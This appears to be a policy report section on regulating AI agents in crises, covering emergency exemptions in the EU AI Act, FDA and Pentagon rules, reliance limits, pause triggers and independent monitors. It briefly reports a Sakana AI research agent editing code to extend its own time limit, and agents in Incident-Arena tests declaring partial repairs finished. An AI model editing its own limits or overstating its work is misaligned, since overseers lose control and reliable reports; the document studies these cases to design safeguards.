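| Conditions | Cases | Failures | Failure rate could be as high as | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 500 | 0 | 0.6% | Pass |
| Simulated blackout, phones working | 500 | 0 | 0.6% | Pass |
| Simulated blackout, phones down | 10 | 0 | 26% | Inconclusive |
| Earthquake | 0 | None | 100% | Not tested |

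The company could honestly say that its service failed in none of 500 simulated blackouts with working phones, and describe how it built the simulations, but that would not justify calling the service safe in blackouts. "No known failures in earthquakes" would be true but misleading. With no tests, the 1/(t + 2) rule gives a failure probability of 50 per cent, but that number reflects only ignorance.

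Evaluators can still estimate the worst-case harm from an untested regime by assuming that the system always fails there. Suppose the regime accounts for one decision in 1,000, people leave 90 per cent of those decisions to the system, and each failure does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The harm could then equal that of 18,000 ordinary failures per million decisions, nearly twice the total in the original worked example. If the result were only 18, the missing tests would hardly matter.

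## What should the rules for deploying AI agents require?

A company with no test results for earthquakes still has to decide whether its system may run during one. Governments face similar decisions, and the law often lets them use a system in an emergency on less evidence than they would normally require. Such exemptions reduce testing by design, just when people may be relying on the system more.

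### Emergency exemptions

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* for high-risk AI systems, a procedure to show that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system to be used before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, health, or key infrastructure. The permission lasts for a "limited period" with no fixed maximum. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements, and other member states and the European Commission have 15 days to object.

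In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission, provided they request it during the use or soon afterwards. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. Discarding the output suits a face-recognition match or a risk score, but it would do little if an AI agent had already shut down part of a water network.

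Article 46 has applied since August 2026, but few of the requirements it allows exemptions from apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Those products also keep their own emergency exemptions.

American regulators used two kinds of exemption for medical software in 2020. One, the *emergency use authorisation*, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow an unapproved product once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies doing so. The FDA must have reason to believe that the product may work, that its benefits outweigh its risks and that no adequate approved alternative is available. In 2020 it authorised software that predicts which intensive-care patients will deteriorate. An authorisation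 lasts until the FDA revokes it or the secretary ends the declaration.

The other kind is *enforcement discretion*, in which an agency announces that it will not object if companies skip a requirement. In April 2020 the FDA did this for some apps that treat psychiatric disorders, as long as they created no undue risk. The policy lapsed in November 2023, 180 days after the public health emergency ended, but the FDA can still grant emergency authorisations.

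Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development, and three must approve them again before troops use them. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, with no time limit. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate testing rules, so these presumably still apply. But senior officials use the review to check that the tests were realistic, and a waiver removes that check.

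Outsiders can't tell how often the Pentagon has used the waiver. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that in 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had been required to go through the review. Either no weapon had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for 2026, now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. The law doesn't limit how long a waiver can last.

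These terms may change. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law.

### Are such exemptions justified?

The US exemption for COVID-19 tests came too late. In February 2020 the test kits that the government had sent to laboratories were faulty, and other laboratories needed FDA authorisation to use their own tests. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their tests once they had checked them, provided they applied for authorisation within 15 working days. By then the virus had been spreading largely unseen for weeks.

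In March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without applying for authorisation. Many of the tests were inaccurate, and the agency reversed the policy on 4 May. Two of its officials later wrote that the policy had been flawed. The March policy gave companies no deadline for submitting evidence, whereas the February exemption postponed the evidence by a few weeks.

Military officials also argue for speed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a counter-drone task force spokesperson who rejects "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The argument is strong when the alternative is no defence at all. But Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the Pentagon's waiver as one of the directive's significant loopholes, and a waiver with no end date can outlast the threat that justified it.

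The directive also permanently waives the senior review for systems that defend bases and ships against very fast or very large attacks, if an operator supervises them and they aim only at equipment. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this is justified because such systems have existed for decades and existing reviews are sufficient. But the Patriot system, which would probably qualify, had been in service for years by 2003, when it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in skies full of coalition aircraft. Long experience with a system justifies an exemption only in conditions similar to those where it has been used.

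An emergency exemption is easiest to defend if it postpones evidence until a fixed date and covers only the emergency that justified it. Article 46 comes fairly close to this, but it is unclear how an authority can conclude that a system meets the requirements before the assessment meant to show that it does. The authority would have to do a quick assessment of its own or trust the maker's documents.

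### Approval for named conditions

Regulators could approve an agent for specific operating conditions instead of once for all uses. Aviation already works this way in part. Many small aircraft are approved to fly in ordinary weather but not into known icing, which requires the manufacturer to get a separate certification. The Pentagon's directive requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's intended operating environment differs substantially from the one approved.

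An approval for "computer operations" would be too broad for an AI agent. A better one might cover single faults and the loss of one data centre, and list measurable signs of each. If conditions match neither, the agent should fall back to its narrowest permissions. Otherwise it would keep its normal permissions in an unforeseen crisis.

Testing an agent separately in each set of operating conditions would require more cases. Showing that an agent fails less than 5 per cent of the time takes 59 cases without a failure, so doing this for ten sets of conditions would take 590. By August 2027, each EU country must have a regulatory sandbox running, where companies can test AI under supervision before release. Companies could run some of these tests there.

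The main objection is that crises can be hard to recognize. A pilot can see ice on the wing, but an agent that mistakes a cyberattack for a routine fault will apply the wrong set of permissions. Companies might also define their regimes so that none of them covers the awkward cases. Approval by regime therefore needs a second safeguard that works even when nobody has identified the regime correctly.

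### Limits on how fast reliance may rise

Aviation regulators have let reliance grow in steps before. Twin-engine airliners once had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 American regulators began to allow 120 minutes for suitable aircraft, and in 1988 extended this to 180 minutes for airlines with a year's experience at 120.

A similar rule for an AI agent could tie reliance to the number of crisis cases it has passed. Let *H* be the most harm that a regulator will accept from the crisis per million decisions, *p* the number of those decisions that arise in the crisis, *s* the harm per failure, and *f*ₘₐₓ the highest failure rate that is still plausible after testing. The greatest share of crisis decisions that people may leave to the agent is then

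rₘₐₓ = H / (p × fₘₐₓ × s)

In the earlier worked example, 10,000 of every million decisions arose in the crisis and a failure there did 20 units of harm. If the regulator accepts 1,000 units, the limits are:

| Crisis cases passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Greatest permitted reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 50% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 100% |

Such a rule would have applied to England's exam grades in 2020. Reliance on an algorithm jumped within one summer, and no one had tested the algorithm with the teachers' rankings it depended on.

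However, a limit on reliance can do harm when people perform worse than the agent. If people fail on 10 per cent of crisis decisions and an agent fails on 5 per cent, capping the agent's share of those decisions at 10 per cent would result in 19,000 units of harm per million decisions, compared with 10,000 if the agent took every crisis decision. The cap should therefore not apply when even the agent's highest plausible failure rate is below the measured human rate. This exception also gives companies a reason to measure how well their staff perform in a crisis, which few of them know.

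### Triggers for pausing an agent

Before a crisis begins, organisations need to have decided who can stop an agent. Passi and Singh recommend that they specify in advance who can halt an agent, cancel its access to other systems or demand that it repeat its work. Those people also need time and training for the task. European rules on trading algorithms already require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

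A person may notice a problem too late, so some triggers should work automatically. They could include a repair that does not last, several alerts with no common cause, or the loss of the data that engineers use to monitor the service. These triggers have to be outside the agent's control. Passi and Singh describe an early research agent from Sakana AI that ran into time limits on its experiments. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

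Most automatic pauses will be false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a company faces an unrecognised emergency on two days a year. A trigger that catches 90 per cent of these and goes off wrongly on 2 per cent of other days will go off about nine times a year, and about seven of those will be false alarms. Staff may then raise the threshold until the trigger catches few real emergencies.

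A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. The first trigger might only slow the agent down or remove its permission to delete data, and a second might stop it from making any changes. The pause also needs testing, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave things worse than if it had finished or never started. When paused, the agent should complete the current step or undo it.

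### Staff who can take over

If an agent stops, the people who replace it have to take over everything it was doing. During the San Francisco blackout, many cars needed help at once, but the company had sized its staff for normal demand.

The earlier queue formula shows how many staff are enough. If requests arrive at a rate *λ* for *T* hours, and nobody should wait longer than *w* hours, staff must be able to clear at least

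μ = λ × T / (T + w)

requests an hour. In that example, a blackout raised requests to 1,500 an hour while staff could clear 1,200. To keep every wait below one minute through a two-hour blackout, they would have to clear about 1,488, which means a team about 24 per cent larger. On an ordinary day with 1,000 requests an hour, a third of that capacity would be idle.

Companies will object to paying for idle staff, but a rule need not require it. A company could instead run a fifth fewer cars, which would cut requests during the blackout to the 1,200 that its staff can clear. Sharing reserve staff with other companies is cheaper still, but it works only if their emergencies happen at different times. If one AI model fails and every customer's agent stops, those customers will all call the same contractors.

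The closest existing rule is California's requirement that robotaxi companies answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. It specifies the result and lets companies decide how to achieve it, which seems sensible. To enforce it properly, the state would have to test the companies with many calls at once.

Staff also need practice without the system. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS. Where an agent fixes outages, engineers can get this practice with little added downtime. In the earlier example, the agent fixed 80 outages a year in 10 minutes each, while an engineer took half an hour per outage. Giving engineers 10 of those outages would add only 3 hours and 20 minutes of downtime a year.

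But those would be the easy outages, since the agent could have fixed them, so engineers also need unannounced drills on harder faults.

### Suppliers and reviews

An organisation that uses two suppliers can keep working when one fails. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to assess whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier and to plan how they would leave it. A second supplier costs money and takes staff time, and its model may make the same mistakes as the first supplier's.

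Reviews after a crisis are cheaper. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about incidents that often caused no harm, and people who report them get some protection from penalties. The draft US defence bill would create a similar repository for autonomous weapons, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Like accident reports, such a repository would leave out the crises that the system handled well. Organisations should review those too, or at least count them. A review may show that a successful repair depended on luck. The usual objection is that recording near misses creates evidence for people who sue the company. NASA's scheme suggests that some protection for honest reports helps, but too much would let companies hide what they know.

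A company that buys an agent may not have the records it needs. Passi and Singh want customers to insist on access to the relevant logs before they adopt an agent, and to define in advance what counts as an incident. Their definition includes cases where the agent reached a plausible result by an unsound method, which a count of outages would leave out.

### When safeguards conflict

A pause prevents a bad action but can withdraw a service that others depend on. Suppose ten companies each process a tenth of a country's card payments, and each can handle 25 per cent more than usual. If two of them pause, the other eight have just enough capacity to carry the load. If a third pauses, payments start to fail. If all ten use the same trigger for pausing, one alarming event could stop every card payment in the country, even though each company had followed its rules. The trading systems that paused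 together in the flash crash of 2010 had a similar effect.

If companies used different triggers for pausing their agents, fewer would pause at once, but regulators could not test one common standard. It is often better to pause only part of what an agent does. A payment company can stop its agent from changing the software while the software keeps processing payments. A partial pause is harder for a robotaxi company, because a parked car can't carry passengers. Regulators could set a minimum level of service that must continue during a pause. Someone also has to count how many companies would pause in response to the same event, which no single company can do.

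Using several suppliers conflicts with the limits on reliance. In the table above, 600 clean crisis cases justify leaving every crisis decision to one agent. If a company splits those cases between two suppliers, each agent has passed only 300, which justifies leaving half of the crisis decisions to the two combined. The company must then run more tests, keep more decisions for people or accept the risks of a single supplier.

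Customers and suppliers may also disagree about who can pause an agent. A supplier that finds a dangerous fault may want to switch the agent off everywhere, while a customer in an emergency may need it to keep running. The presidential memorandum that Crowell & Moring describe refers to acts that "disable or degrade" an AI system, and this wording may limit a supplier's freedom to switch off an agent the government uses. Contracts should settle the question before an emergency, and agreement is easier if the agent can run in a limited mode.

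### An agent that manages outages

A hypothetical company runs prescription software for hospitals. Its AI agent can restart programs, undo recent updates and move work between data centres. The company has tested the agent only on single faults and simulated losses of a data centre. The agent passed all 300 tests of the first kind and all 100 of the second, so its failure rate is plausibly below 1 per cent for single faults and below 3 per cent for data-centre losses.

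| | Ordinary day | Known emergency | Unrecognised emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A program crashes | A data centre loses power | A faulty update gradually corrupts prescriptions |
| What people know | One fault explains the alerts | An engineer has declared an emergency | Nobody knows yet |
| What the agent may do alone | Restart the program or undo the last update | Move work to another data centre, up to the load it was tested at | Ordinary repairs until a limit is reached, then only collect evidence and call engineers |
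| What needs approval | Deleting data or changing security settings | Any step outside the rehearsed plan | Every change, once the limit is reached |
| Who is on call | One engineer | A full team | One engineer at first, then a full team |

The last column is the difficult one because the agent starts with the permissions it has on an ordinary day. At 2 a.m. the corrupted records slow the database, and the agent restarts it. The service recovers for five minutes, then slows again. A separate monitoring program, which the agent cannot change, requires every repair to last half an hour. When the restart fails this test, the program removes the agent's permission to make changes and calls an engineer.

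The company can't leave this judgement to the agent. In the Incident-Arena tests, agents that completed only part of a repair usually declared the job finished. This agent might have done the same, or overwritten good prescriptions with an old backup.

The limit can also increase downtime. Suppose the agent reaches it 20 times a year. In 18 of these cases, the agent would have repaired the fault in another 10 minutes, but an engineer takes 50, which adds 12 hours of downtime a year. In the other two, the agent would have made things worse, so the limit reduces total downtime only if it saves an average of more than 6 hours in each. For prescriptions, the limit could be worthwhile even if it saved much less time, because a wrong dose is worse than a delay.

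If the update corrupted prescriptions without slowing anything down, no limit would help and no alert would go off. The engineers would be like the crew of the Royal Majesty, whose chart wrongly showed the ship on course. The company needs a check that does not depend on its own software, such as having pharmacists compare a few prescriptions each day with what the doctors say they ordered. Hospitals also need a way to prescribe on paper while the software is down.

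### What present rules cover

Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, makers will have to tell customers about foreseeable circumstances that could make a system less accurate or reliable. They will also have to design it so that people can interrupt it and stay aware of automation bias. Customers must suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a serious risk.

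Many agents will fall outside these requirements. AI can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendments exclude software that serves only efficiency, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendments mention agentic AI just once, in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is qualified to assess.

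The amendments also leave a high-risk system exempt if it goes on the market before the requirements apply. The exemption lasts until the system's design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a customer starts using an exempt agent in emergencies, its design stays the same, so the new use would not end the exemption.

The Pentagon's directive addresses changing conditions better. It requires monitoring to identify when a change in a weapon's operating environment calls for more testing. But it excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, such as military agents that defend or attack computer networks. The Senate's draft bill would give the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing the job of making sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but that office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according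 to the Arms Control Association.

Standards bodies have partly addressed the problem. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023) recommends that organisations document how far a system's performance carries over to conditions beyond those of its development, and show that the system can fail safely beyond the limits of its knowledge. Both recommendations are right, but the framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark. European standards for high-risk AI are late, which is one reason the EU postponed its requirements.

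The large AI developers' safety frameworks mostly set safeguards according to what a model is capable of, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They contain little about customers who move an agent from routine work to handling a regional blackout. Anthropic advises reviewing an agent's actions during high-stakes changes to live systems, but does not make this a condition of use.

None of these rules limits how far reliance on an agent may rise without new evidence. Among them, only California's 30-second rule for robotaxis sets how quickly people must be able to respond when many systems need help at once. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release. The Commission could start by asking companies to report how many decisions they left to the system and how many of those went wrong, with separate counts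 for ordinary days and emergencies.
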